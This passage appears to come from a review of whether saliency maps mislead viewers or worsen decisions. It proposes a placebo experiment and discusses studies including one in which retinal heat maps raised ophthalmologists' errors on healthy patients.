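A participant who ignored the maps entirely would also show no improvement, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that maps mislead people. Showing that maps create false beliefs requires finding people who are wrong because of the map, and preferably confident about it. The existing evidence is indirect. Viewers often accept one drawing of a set of attributions and reject another drawing of the same numbers, so at least some of their judgements depend on how the attributions are drawn. In the clicking experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about the network whose features they located worst,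 but they saw photographs and synthetic images as well as heat maps.

A sharper test would include a placebo. One group would see maps from the trained network, another would see the output of an edge detector presented as a saliency map, and a third would see no maps. Everyone would predict how the network responds when part of a photograph is missing, and say how sure they are. If Leavitt and Morcos are right, the edge pictures should make people more confident than no maps would, but no more accurate. If confidence rises only with the real maps, or not at all, their claim is wrong for that kind of map. The placebo matters because, as the dead salmon study showed, a normal analysis can produce a sensible-looking result when there is nothing to find.

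For now, it is reasonable to believe that viewers misjudge some saliency maps, because the maps can be so misleading. It is much less certain how often they do this and how firmly they hold the false beliefs that result.

### Whether maps lead to worse decisions

Leavitt and Morcos call the uncritical use of saliency methods in medical imaging a significant safety risk. The two prediction studies they cite don't test this, because no participant had to make a diagnosis or decide whether to accept a network's answer.

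In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to judge whether a classifier's labels were right. On photographs of dog breeds, a hard task for most people, those who had saliency maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps may not account for the whole gap, since people who know little about dogs might overrule a good classifier even without them. On more varied photographs, the maps were no more useful than showing people similar images from the training data.

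The most relevant experiment for medicine is in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres et al., 2019). Ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina unaided, with a network's grades, or with the grades and a heat map. The grades alone made them more accurate. With both, they were more accurate than unaided on patients with the disease, but less accurate on those without it.

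One possible reason for the errors is how the maps are drawn. If a program scales each map to its own maximum, even the map of a healthy eye will have a bright spot, and a doctor may look for a lesion there. It would take another experiment to find out whether a fixed scale would have prevented the errors.

Maps can also improve decisions. Selvaraju and colleagues used heat maps to find that a network was relying on faces and hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. They changed the training data, and accuracy rose. Unlike a doctor reading a heat map while patients wait, these researchers were looking for a fault and had time to test their suspicion by retraining the network.

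Courtroom research gives another reason not to assume that saliency maps do harm. Hook and Farah review mock-jury experiments in which expert testimony about neuroscience influenced verdicts, but adding a brain image had no further effect, despite ethicists' long-standing worries about such images.

There is evidence that saliency maps worsen decisions, but only on particular tasks and, in the retinal study, for one group of patients. A hospital considering heat maps should compare doctors who see only the network's answer with doctors who also see the map. It should report the results separately for healthy and sick patients, because a single average could hide extra false alarms among the healthy if detection improved among the sick.
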